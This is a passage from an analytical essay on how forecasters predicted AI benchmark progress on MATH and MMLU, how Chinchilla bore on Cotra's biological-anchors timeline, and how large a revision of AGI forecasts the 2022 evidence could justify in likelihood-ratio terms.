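| davinci-002, OpenAI's newest public model | 19.1% |
| Minerva, 540 billion parameters, one attempt | 33.6% |
| Minerva, 540 billion parameters, most common of 64 answers | 50.3% |

Hendrycks and colleagues had been about right that size alone would do little. Their trend line gives roughly 10% for a model of PaLM's size, and PaLM scored 8.8%, although the comparison is loose because PaLM had not had GPT-2's extra training. But they had no way to extrapolate how soon somebody would find improvements that took less computing than added size. Better training text added about 25 points to PaLM's score, and taking the most common of many sampled answers added another 17. A Minerva model with only 8 billion parameters scored 14.1%.

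The jump from 6.9% to 50.3% also overstates how much AI improved in the meantime. OpenAI's public model could already score 19.1%, more than the panel had forecast for June, but nobody had published such a result. The old record was low partly because few people had tried to beat it with a large model and a good prompt.

The June 2022 result depended heavily on the date of publication. Lewkowycz and colleagues list 6.9% as the best published score before theirs, so if they had published one day later, the result would have been 6.9% and a forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. A day's delay would not have affected the later questions. The panel expected 21% by June 2023, 31% by June 2024 and 52% by June 2025, so Minerva had nearly reached the 2025 forecast three years early.

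Minerva's score does not seem to come from memorised answers. Lewkowycz and colleagues searched the mathematical web pages in its training data for the 100 problems that a mid-sized version had solved most consistently across repeated attempts, and found none of them. Changing the wording or the numbers in 20 problems did not consistently lower its accuracy. After reading a sample of its solutions, they estimated that about 8% of those with the right answer contained faulty reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest level.

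Minerva's mathematical ability was still uneven. The largest version scored 65% on Poland's national mathematics exam, above the previous year's national average of 57%, but it correctly solved only a little over 20% of additions with 18-digit numbers. Lewkowycz and colleagues judged its performance to be well below that of people.

#### Too late for Metaculus

Minerva can't have caused the Metaculus revisions of that spring, because it came out after them. The weak-AI median had already reached January 2029 on 19 June. On 3 July, three days after Google published Minerva, the median was about two months later. Metaculus users did react to Minerva on a narrower question, moving their forecast of when an AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad from about ten years away to about seven.

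Results published by April 2022 showed that language models had beaten the panel's forecast on MMLU by a wide margin. On MATH, the best published score was still 6.9%, and progress looked slower than the panel had expected.

### Would AI researchers have done better?

Steinhardt thought the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than his panel, partly because he himself had expected slower progress than the panel did. In August 2021 the panel's forecast of more than 50% on MATH by 2025 had astonished him, and he had written that he wasn't sure the top of his own range would include it. Yet he considered himself somewhat more optimistic about the pace of progress than most researchers, and some of his students thought he was much more optimistic. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what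 models could do.

This is weak evidence because it relies on one person's surprise and some conversations. Steinhardt acknowledged that nobody had recorded researchers' forecasts in advance, and he suggested that researchers who wanted to defend their reputations should start recording their forecasts.

He had better evidence that the panel's mistake was not just carelessness. For about $2,500 he had commissioned a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, and had let them draw whatever distribution they liked. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score in 2026 would be higher than Minerva's 50.3%.

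Eli Lifland, a Samotsvety member who also forecast in the Hypermind contest, thought the limit on width had probably mattered less for MATH than for MMLU. He estimated a 40% chance that, without the limit, the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

Lifland thought he had underestimated how many easy improvements people would find once GPT-3 had drawn them to language models. He also thought he should have paid more attention to earlier benchmarks such as SuperGLUE, a set of language tests on which models overtook people about a year and a half after its release. Another reader of Steinhardt's results pointed to LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster in August 2021 could have looked up both results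 and allowed for a sudden jump on MATH without knowing what would cause it.

### The second year

In July 2022, after an hour's discussion with his research group, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the following June. For MATH, he considered how much each possible improvement, such as more training text or a better way to choose between answers, might add. He also extended the recent trend, which would bring the best score to about 85%. But progress on a new benchmark usually slows after the first big gains, and at 60% of the recent rate the score would reach 71%. He settled on a median of 73%.

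For MMLU he noticed that nobody had yet combined the strengths of two existing models. Chinchilla averaged 54.9% on the 19 scientific and mathematical subjects, and Minerva averaged 75.0%. Using Minerva's results for those subjects would raise Chinchilla's overall score by

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

to 74.2%. The Hypermind median for June 2023 was only 72.5%, less than one could get from models that already existed. Steinhardt thought this was too low and chose 82%.

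| | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median, July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus median, July 2022 | 74% | close to Steinhardt's |
| Best score | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 with further training, and the MMLU record from GPT-4 itself. Both results fell well within Steinhardt's distributions, at the 41st and 66th percentiles. He judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had, and that Hypermind had done worst because the MMLU result was again far outside its predicted range.

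Steinhardt also compared these forecasts with those from a tournament that had asked superforecasters and AI experts about the same benchmarks. He provisionally placed the experts third and the superforecasters fourth. The tournament had asked about 2024, so he had to compare its forecasts with Metaculus's August 2023 forecasts for that year. With only two benchmarks, luck could easily change the order.

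Still, the follow-up shows that people could correct the mistake of 2021 fairly quickly. A year later, Metaculus users and Steinhardt no longer underestimated progress by much, using only public information and some arithmetic. The experts had also done better than Steinhardt expected from his informal conversations, and he suggested that having to commit to numbers had made them think harder.

Forecasters who predict next year's MMLU score well may not be able to predict when AGI will arrive. Even on shorter-term questions about AI, Metaculus forecasters had a mixed record. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions from a set that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. The forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. Prieto found no overall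 bias in either direction. He doubted that some of the measures mattered much, because the computing questions, for instance, were partly about supercomputers rarely used for AI.

Prieto also mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 earlier AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that Metaculus had expected too much progress. So a user who checked the site's record in April 2022 would have found no general tendency to underestimate AI progress that needed correcting.

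### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament in Steinhardt's comparison, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, covered threats to humanity including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its 169 participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the hope was for experts to contribute knowledge, for superforecasters to contribute judgement, and for the two groups to converge. They did not converge on most of the risks.

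The superforecasters and experts also disagreed about AGI. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, while the experts gave it 9%. This is an odd test because it depends on Bostrom's opinion as well as on AI, but the superforecasters clearly thought AGI was very unlikely that soon.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, lists the average probability each group had given to the actual outcome on each of four measures of AI progress.

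| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The forecasters had less excuse than Steinhardt's original panel, because Chinchilla was public before the tournament opened and Minerva appeared near its beginning. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, barely above the score Minerva had just reached. They later raised their forecasts, but on the whole not by enough, even though at least one participant cited the results of Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate AI again.

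Superforecasters and experts both expected too much of climate technology, so a general habit of expecting slow change does not easily explain their AI forecasts. Direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable energy cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

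Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that these rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

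The institute also looked for a connection between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, and found almost none. But the accuracy scores combined questions about AI with others on topics such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so they could not distinguish someone who was good at forecasting MMLU but bad at forecasting carbon capture. The beliefs concerned how likely various catastrophes were by 2100, not when AGI would arrive. The AI results may therefore still be relevant to AGI dates.

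### Forecasts for 2025

More recent forecasts suggest that people now underestimate progress on benchmarks by less, and less consistently. Epoch AI analysed the forecasts of 421 people who took a survey on where AI would stand at the end of 2025. These people were very different from the superforecasters of 2022. AI Digest, which organised the survey, had recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

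| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
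| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts were less bold than the starting scores make them look. Around the time the survey opened, a new OpenAI model, o3, raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 71.7%, and some participants knew this. Even so, the median forecast was very close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The largest miss was on AI revenue, which participants underestimated by almost half, although they expected AI to transform the world within a few years.

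The survey also shows that forecasting benchmarks can be a separate skill from predicting when AGI will arrive. People who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better overall than people who expected them sooner, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because one of them thinks high scores are weaker evidence that AGI is near.

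### From benchmark scores to AGI

Scores that beat forecasts are a reason to expect AGI sooner, because people base their AGI dates partly on how quickly they think AI gains new abilities. Someone who expected a score of 12.7% on MATH when the actual score was 50.3% was wrong about that pace, and has no reason to trust the AGI date she based on it. One of Lifland's readers argued that since all the errors had been in the same direction, people should also expect human-level AI earlier.

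Lifland partly agreed. He raised his probability of TAI by 2036 from about 10% to 20%, and his median moved from about 2060 to about 2050. He attributed the change partly to the MATH results, and partly to Daniel Kokotajlo's work and to rethinking his own doubts about short timelines. His date for an olympiad gold medal moved further, from 2047 to 2033. He warned against reading too much into a few results, and mentioned the 2021 analysis in which Metaculus forecasts had, if anything, overestimated progress. He also admitted that he had no good method for turning a surprising score into a new AGI date, and thought very few people had one.

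One reply is that the benchmarks were easier than people had believed, as Barnett concluded about MATH. A forecaster who gets a score wrong may have misjudged either the model's ability or the test's difficulty. The 19.1% from OpenAI's general-purpose model supports this reply. But the test's difficulty can't explain everything, because further training and repeated attempts raised the score by 41 points over PaLM's on the same test. Forecasters also underestimated AI on Olympiad problems, which are much harder than most of MATH, though nobody could have known that in 2022.

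Another reply is that the forecasters weren't specialists. Sempere (2023) argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. A participant in the 2022 tournament complained that neither side seemed to know much about AI that the participant didn't already know. The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four AI outcomes. If a crowd gets a score wrong because it hasn't followed the field, an AI researcher who had expected that score learns only about the crowd, not about AI.

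This reply weakens the case that people who were not surprised should revise their forecasts a lot, but it also weakens a common reason for long timelines. Anyone who dismisses the superforecasters' benchmark forecasts as uninformed can't also rely on their estimate of a 1% chance of AGI by 2030. The experts' better record on AI is a reason to give their 9% estimate more weight, though it doesn't prove that estimate right.

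A forecaster who accepts the inference still has to decide how far to move her date. In April 2022 that depended mostly on how she interpreted a single benchmark, MMLU, on which Chinchilla was nearly two years ahead of the panel's schedule. If she concluded that AI was two years further along than she had thought, she would move a weak-AI date of 2042 to about 2040. If she concluded instead that AI was advancing twice as fast, the remaining 20 years would become ten and her date would be 2032, about where the Metaculus median stood on 21 April. The second interpretation needs much more support than one test over eight months could provide, especially when the best published score on MATH had not improved.

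## Whether Chinchilla brought transformative AI nearer or pushed it back

Chinchilla scored well on MMLU and also changed the rule for calculating how much training compute a model of a given size needs. Forecasters moved their dates earlier if they were estimating the cost of reaching a given level of performance, and later if they were estimating the cost of training a model as large as a brain.

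### The same performance for less compute

In the formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, the six is the number of operations each parameter needs for each token: about two (a multiplication and an addition) to make a guess, and about four to work out how to correct it. For DeepMind's two models the formula gives

Gopher: 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP

Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

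These figures are approximate, and Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two compute budgets as equal. Since Chinchilla performed better, a laboratory could now match Gopher's performance with less compute.

Comparing two models trained with equal compute doesn't show how much less compute the better method needs to reach the same performance. Comparing Chinchilla with Megatron-Turing NLG gives a rough minimum for the reduction. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens of text, which took about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly one and a half times as much as Chinchilla's training. The real reduction was probably larger, because Chinchilla did clearly better on nearly every test the two models shared. If it were fourfold, to take an illustrative figure, any given level of performance would arrive about a year and a half sooner on Cotra's 2020 assumptions.

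The saving should also increase with scale. Given a hundred times Gopher's compute, a laboratory following Kaplan's 2020 scaling law would build a model about 30 times larger, while one following Hoffmann's would build a model ten times larger and use the rest of the compute to train it on more text.

### More data for a model of fixed size

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, began with the size of the model instead of its performance. Her transformative model would do about 10^16 FLOP for each second of thinking. Dividing by 30, a ratio she based on existing neural networks, gave about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She then estimated the training data with the formula

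data points = 1,700 × parameters^0.8

A model with twice as many parameters would therefore need only 1.74 times as much data, rather than the twice as much that Hoffmann's results indicate. The table shows the effect of making a model 100 times larger under each rule, including the one laboratories had been following.

| Rule | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's, for the lowest error on a given budget | about 5.5 times | about 550 times |
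| Cotra's, data growing as parameters^0.8 | about 40 times | about 4,000 times |
| Chinchilla's, data growing in proportion to parameters | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The last row requires two and a half times as much compute as the one above it, which delays the larger model by about a year on Cotra's assumptions. The gap is wider for larger models. For a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters, her formula gives about 650 trillion data points, while Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter gives 6,000 trillion. Training on about nine times as much data takes about nine times as much compute, which delays the model by nearly two and a half years.

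Cotra's overall median would move less than that. Her lifetime and evolution anchors estimate compute without a scaling law, and the model in her genome anchor is too small for the new rule to matter much. The rule greatly raises the compute estimate only for the three anchors based on a brain-sized network, which together carry 65% of the weight.

Cotra's formula also called for more training data than the laboratories were using. For a model of Gopher's size, it gives about 2.4 trillion tokens, eight times what DeepMind used. Her forecast had therefore already allowed for much of the extra text that Chinchilla showed was worthwhile.

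### The old recipe was still available

Two days after the Chinchilla paper appeared, a machine-learning blogger, nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, suggested that it had implications for Cotra's biological anchors forecast. Jacob Hilton, an AI researcher, replied that a transformative model 100,000 times larger than current ones would need ten times more compute than Cotra had estimated, which pushed her forecast back by a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo instead thought the paper should shorten timelines overall, because developers could now reach any level of performance with less compute. He suggested reducing the number of parameters the forecast required.

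The two replies are compatible, as nostalgebraist explained. Chinchilla ought to bring the actual arrival of TAI nearer, unless developers run short of data, but it made Cotra's calculated date later because her calculation fixed the number of parameters. Her method estimates when developers can afford a model that uses enough compute when it runs, and doesn't account for how much models that use less compute improve in the meantime. nostalgebraist then remembered that Cotra had also given substantial weight to data growing in proportion to model size or faster, and decided that Chinchilla's result mattered less than it had first seemed.

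Hilton didn't think the efficiency gain amounted to several years of unexpected progress, so he expected it to affect the date much less. In the paper's largest runs, extra compute also reduced the error slightly less than the earlier trend predicted, a hint that future gains would be harder to get. nostalgebraist suspected that one benefit of larger models, faster learning from each token, was running out, and that adding text improved models more slowly than Kaplan had estimated.

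The same argument resumed in August in the comments on Cotra's post about her revised timeline. She had counted Chinchilla as a reason for a later date, because a model of the size she had assumed would need more data. One reader was confused about how discovering a better recipe could make TAI harder to build, since Kaplan's recipe still worked as well as before and anyone could keep using it.

Another reader answered that the effect depended on the target. If the brain was trained with roughly the best balance of size and experience, a brain-sized network should have the best balance too, and Chinchilla showed that this required more data. If the target was a particular error score, a more efficient training method could only bring it nearer. The first reader accepted the logic but thought the assumption about the brain was surely wrong, and far too uncertain to outweigh the fact that developers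 could now improve their models more cheaply.

The objection is a good one, because a scaling law of this kind gives the amount of data at which a large model becomes worth building, not the amount it needs to become capable. With less data, a smaller model would do almost as well. A network with 3 × 10^14 parameters trained on 650 trillion data points would still be no worse than Cotra supposed in 2020, though Hoffmann's results mean that a developer could have used the compute better.

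Cotra had a reason to fix the size, though. The brain is the only known example of general intelligence, and forecasters can at least estimate its size. A forecaster who fixes performance instead has to decide how low a model's error must be for the model to transform the economy, which nobody knew in 2022. Later forecasters tried to avoid relying on the brain. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses scaling laws to estimate the compute required, then compares it with the compute available, adjusted for better algorithms. In such a forecast, a more efficient training method counts as more compute, so it brings the date nearer.

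### Whether the brain is larger than it needs to be

One of Cotra's readers argued that brain size was probably a poor target because animals and engineers face different constraints. A developer can collect more text fairly cheaply. An animal that needs twice as much experience has to spend twice as long acquiring it, or take in information twice as fast. Evolution may therefore have favoured a large brain that learns from little data over a smaller one that would need more.

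Cotra's figures imply that the brain's ratio of parameters to data would be unusual for a language model. She estimated that a person takes about a billion seconds to reach peak productivity, and that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If each second counts as one data point and each synapse as one parameter, the brain has at least 100,000 parameters for every data point, whereas Chinchilla had 20 data points for every parameter. If brains followed the same scaling law as language models, a far smaller network with far more experience could do as well with the same compute, and a brain-sized one would be wasteful.

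But brains may not follow the Chinchilla scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues measured one type of network on one type of text, and another commenter pointed out that people outperform such networks on many tasks after the equivalent of only a few billion tokens. People also start with simple material before moving on to harder material, and can choose what to study next. These advantages might completely change the best balance between model size and data.

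Counting evolution as part of the brain's training can even reverse the argument. The total data is then enormous, and the brain looks too small for it, perhaps because large brains need so much energy. But the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify the strength of every synapse, so most of what an adult knows must come from experience.

Another objection is that a large network learns more from the same new information than a small network that has caught up with it in performance. If AGI has to master unfamiliar work as quickly as a person does, size may have a benefit that tests of present ability don't measure. Cotra held a similar view in 2020, but by August 2022 she no longer applied it to the first transformative models.

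Nobody in these exchanges could show how small a transformative model might be. But the argument that Chinchilla pushed transformative AI back assumes that such a model must be brain-sized, so a forecaster who doubts that assumption should also doubt the later date.

### The supply of text

Running out of data is a more serious reason for a later date, because it could slow progress even if TAI doesn't need a brain-sized model. In 2022 nostalgebraist estimated that about 3.2 trillion tokens of public text were available for training. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 160 billion parameters, which would take

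6 × 160 billion × 3.2 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

Google had just used nearly as much computing power to train PaLM. If it had followed Hoffmann's rule, it would have needed nearly all the text on nostalgebraist's list.

A reader of Cotra's August post compared the 3.2 trillion tokens with the 22 trillion data points that the reader said her report required for the median transformative model. The shortfall looks far larger with the formula in her report, which gives 650 trillion data points at her central model size. The reader mentioned private messages, video and audio as other possible sources of data, and added that a developer short of text could train a larger model on less of it by using more compute. In Cotra's longer-horizon anchors, a data point is an attempt at a long task, so developers could generate data by having the model practise in simulations.

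*Chinchilla's wild implications*, a popular post by nostalgebraist, relied on the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to all their runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* found that this formula fitted the data poorly. The poor fit makes estimates of how much a model would gain from more text less reliable, but it doesn't affect counts of how much text exists.

Cotra's readers also disagreed about how long the data shortage would last. One expected rapid improvement because laboratories had had little reason to economise on data, and said they would be surprised if data still seemed as important a limit in 2025. In another discussion, a commenter expected developers to run out of data well before compute. Developers could train on the same text many times or have models write new text, but the commenter gave only a 30% chance that this would make a big difference.

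The estimated supply of text has since grown about a hundredfold. Longterm Wiki, in a table of 2025 figures, cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text, which developers are projected to exhaust between 2026 and 2032. People can't have written a hundred times as much in three years, so the two estimates must measure different things. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, using about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, or some 10,000 times PaLM's compute.

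The limit was therefore much further away than it looked in 2022, though by Epoch AI's projection developers could now be reaching it. It had not stopped progress by 2026, when Astral Codex Ten's retrospective on biological anchors found that the scaling laws had mostly held. But 300 trillion tokens is only a twentieth of what a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would need under Chinchilla's rule. Someone who thinks TAI must be that large and learn mainly from text still has good reason to expect a delay.

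### The larger error in the forecast

The retrospective attributes most of Cotra's error to algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year, not the 30% she had assumed. It relies on John Crox's 2025 assessment of Tom Davidson's version of her model. Crox used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and calculated the growth in "effective compute" by multiplying the growth in compute by the growth in algorithmic efficiency. Compute had grown 3.6-fold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year (calculated from unrounded figures). Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. With the corrected figures, Davidson's model gives a median date for AGI of 2030 instead of 2043.

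*Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which also uses Epoch AI's data to revise Davidson's model, finds growth of about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original. For algorithms alone, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. These agree well with improvement of 200% a year, which corresponds to halving every seven and a half months. The number depends on what researchers measure. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a far higher estimate, but a commenter objected that it was driven by a few models whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms.

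Cotra's main source measured how much compute newer programs needed to match AlexNet. This amount halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by about 68% a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research showed that measured progress can be ten times slower on an easy task like this than on a hard one, because researchers have already found most of the improvements for the easy task. Cotra's estimate of progress would therefore have been much too low even if she had used the 68% rate without reducing it.

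One reader of the retrospective doubted that a single wrong number was to blame. The reader argued that forecasters feel pressure to produce a date that sounds reasonable, and that if Cotra had started with faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to compensate. A reply pointed out that hardly any studies of algorithmic progress existed in 2020, so she had little room to choose a different number. The reader answered that she had found several other ways to shorten the timeline in 2022, so the model could have given an earlier date. The arithmetic doesn't depend on her motives, though there is no way to know what she would have done.

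Chinchilla was itself an example of algorithmic progress, because it reduced the training compute needed for a given capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress in the same way. Chinchilla therefore affected two inputs to Cotra's model. It increased the data needed for a model of fixed size, and it was also evidence that algorithms were improving faster than she had assumed. Counting only the first effect gives a later date for transformative AI, even though Chinchilla helped developers in practice.

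At Cotra's rate of 30% a year, all algorithmic research together should have reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.7 in the two years between Kaplan's paper and Hoffmann's. The comparison with Megatron-Turing NLG alone suggests that a better balance of model size and training text reduced it by a factor of at least 1.5. A fourfold reduction would have equalled more than five years of progress at Cotra's rate. A forecaster in April 2022 could reasonably have suspected that this rate was too low, but one correction to a mistaken rule could not have shown that the true rate was 200%.

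The growth rate also affected the date far more than the data requirement did. The table shows how long it takes, at different growth rates, to close the gap of nine orders of magnitude in training compute between GPT-3 and Cotra's short-horizon anchor, and how much longer it takes if Chinchilla's rule raises the anchor tenfold.

| Growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Extra years if training needs ten times the compute |
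|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year, from Cotra's long-run assumptions | 23 | 2.5 |
| 3.6-fold a year, expected according to Astral Codex Ten | 16 | 1.8 |
| 10.7-fold a year, measured for 2020 to 2025 | 9 | 1.0 |

Moving from the first rate to the last brings the date forward by about 14 years, while the extra data delays it by at most two and a half. The 2022 debate over whether data should grow as the 0.8 power of model size or in direct proportion to it therefore concerned one of the less important numbers in Cotra's forecast. Chinchilla was more useful as evidence about the rate, which Cotra had researched least.

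## How large a revision the evidence could justify

Most people who revised their forecasts in 2022 had no formal model like Cotra's. They had to judge how strongly a few announcements favoured an early date over a late one. Probability theory has a rule for this, which uses odds instead of probabilities. Odds compare the chance that something will happen with the chance that it won't, so a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The rule is

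new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. From anyone's old and new probabilities we can therefore work out the ratio they imply, and then ask whether the evidence was really that strong.

### Cotra's revision as a ratio

Cotra did this calculation in a footnote to her August 2022 post. Her probability of TAI by 2036 had risen from 15% to 35%, which gives

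(0.35 / 0.65) ÷ (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3.05

By her own account, then, what she had seen and worked out since 2020 was about three times more likely if TAI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't.

The ratio depends on the date in the hypothesis. For TAI by 2030, her move from 8% to 15% implies a ratio of about 2. For TAI by 2050, she gave a ratio of 1.5, based on a move from 50% (rounded up from her earlier 47%) to 60%. So she mostly changed her mind about the early 2030s.

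Only part of the 3.05 ratio can come from AI systems, because four of her seven reasons came from further thought and one from correcting an old figure. If the systems she had seen accounted for a ratio of 1.3, which is a guess, they alone would have raised her probability from 15% to 19%.

### The April revision as a ratio

The Metaculus crowd's median for weak AI moved from 2042 to 2033 in the first eighteen days of April, so its chance of weak AI by 2033 rose to 50%. Nobody seems to have recorded what that chance was before the fall, so the calculation needs an assumption. Suppose it was 30%. Then the ratio is

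(0.50 / 0.50) ÷ (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 2.3

The assumption is reasonable, since around 8 April the crowd gave weak AI about a 25% chance before April 2029.

A ratio of 2.3 is not very large. It moved the median by nine years because the crowd's forecast was so spread out. On the assumption above, only 20 percentage points of probability lay between 2033 and 2042, or about 2.2 points a year. In general,

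change in median ≈ change in probability ÷ probability per year near the median

so every point that forecasters moved to an earlier date brought the median forward by more than five months. In October 2026 the middle half of the same forecast covered only about three years, or some 16 points a year. The same shift of 20 points would now move the median by about fifteen months. "Nine years sooner" therefore sounds like a much bigger change of opinion than it was.

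This was still a large revision to make in two or three weeks. On a logarithmic scale, where successive ratios add up, a ratio of 2.3 is about three quarters of the change Cotra made in two years. In the crowd's defence, its question was about a system that talks, does school mathematics and plays a video game, and new language models are stronger evidence about such a system than about a transformation of the economy.

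#### What could add up to 2.3

Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2 had all appeared by then. If they were independent pieces of evidence, each would have needed a likelihood ratio of only 1.33, because 1.33 × 1.33 × 1.33 ≈ 2.3. A ratio of 1.33 means each was a third more likely in a world where weak AI arrives by 2033 than in one where it doesn't, which is a fairly modest claim.

The spring 2022 results weren't independent evidence. Chinchilla and PaLM both showed that large language models were still improving, so a forecaster who had already shortened her forecast because of one should have been less surprised by the other. DALL-E 2 was more separate, though much of its improvement had appeared earlier in GLIDE.

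How surprising a result was doesn't determine the ratio either. Steinhardt's panel had given at most a 5% chance to an MMLU score as high as Chinchilla's by June 2022. For a forecaster who starts at 30%, that 5% could combine an 8.3% chance if weak AI is coming by 2033 with a 3.6% chance if it isn't. The ratio is then 2.3, and Chinchilla alone justifies the whole revision. But the chance could equally be 5% in both cases, and then the score, though surprising, would be no evidence about the date. To choose between these, a forecaster needs a view on the question Barnett and his critics were arguing about, which is why slow progress towards AGI would make high exam scores less likely.

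### Other starting points

Whether a piece of evidence should lead to a forecast of 2033 depends heavily on where the forecaster starts. Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains a method by Tom Davidson that gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, assuming it has not arrived yet. Davidson treats the effort to build AGI as a series of trials, which he defines in three ways. He does not look in detail at how AI systems work, so his figure is a sensible starting point for adding evidence from particular systems.

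| Starting forecast | Chance before | Chance after a ratio of 2.3 | Ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI by 2033, as assumed above | 30% | 50% | 2.3 |
| Weak AI by 2033, a more doubtful crowd | 15% | 29% | 5.7 |
| AGI by 2036, Davidson | 8% | 17% | 11.5 |

Someone who starts from Davidson's figure and finds the spring's results as persuasive as the crowd did should double her probability of AGI by 2036 to 17%, which still makes it unlikely. Even 17% is probably too high, because the results were weaker evidence about AGI than about the four tests in the weak-AI question.

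Forecasters also disagreed about the starting point by much more than the four systems could resolve. In the tournament that closed in October 2022, according to Hadshar, the superforecasters' 90% range for advanced AI ran from 2035 to 2120, which leaves about a 5% chance before 2035. The Metaculus crowd had put weak AI at even odds by 2033. The tournament's question was harder, but after seeing the same systems, the two groups gave odds that differed by a factor of nearly 20 (1 to 19 against 1 to 1), a gap that a ratio of 2.3 would do little to close.

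### Why a forecast should not drift predictably

Alexander's comparison with earlier breakthroughs can also be expressed in odds. If forecasters multiply their odds by 2.3 after every breakthrough and leave them unchanged in between, four more breakthroughs would raise a 50% chance of weak AI by 2033 to 97%, even if all four were ordinary. To avoid this, forecasters have to lower their odds when nothing striking happens.

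An invented example shows how the two kinds of change balance. Suppose a forecaster gives weak AI a 50% chance by 2033. She thinks that a cluster of striking results has a 35% chance of appearing in any half-year if weak AI is coming by then, and a 15% chance if it isn't. The ratio for a cluster is 35/15, or 2.3, so a cluster would raise her forecast to 70%. A quiet half-year has a ratio of 65/85, or 0.76, and would lower it to 43%. Overall she expects a cluster 25% of the time, so her average forecast six months from now is

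0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 43.3% = 50%

which is her forecast today, as the rule behind porby's advice requires.

Even so, her forecast falls a little three times out of four and jumps one time in four. A forecaster who makes no mistakes can therefore produce a long run of small changes in one direction. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gave a simpler case, in which somebody rolls a ten-sided die once a day and asks whether a zero will come up within ten days. The chance starts at about 65% and, as long as no zero appears, falls each day, to 61%, then 57%, and eventually to 0%.

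The rule also applies to probabilities, not to median dates. Suppose someone thinks that AGI, if it hasn't arrived yet, always has a 3.4% chance of arriving in the next year. Her median date is always about twenty years away, so it moves a year later with each year that passes without AGI. This effect could explain only about one of the fifteen years by which the weak-AI date moved later between late 2020 and October 2021.

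#### Whether Metaculus drifts in general

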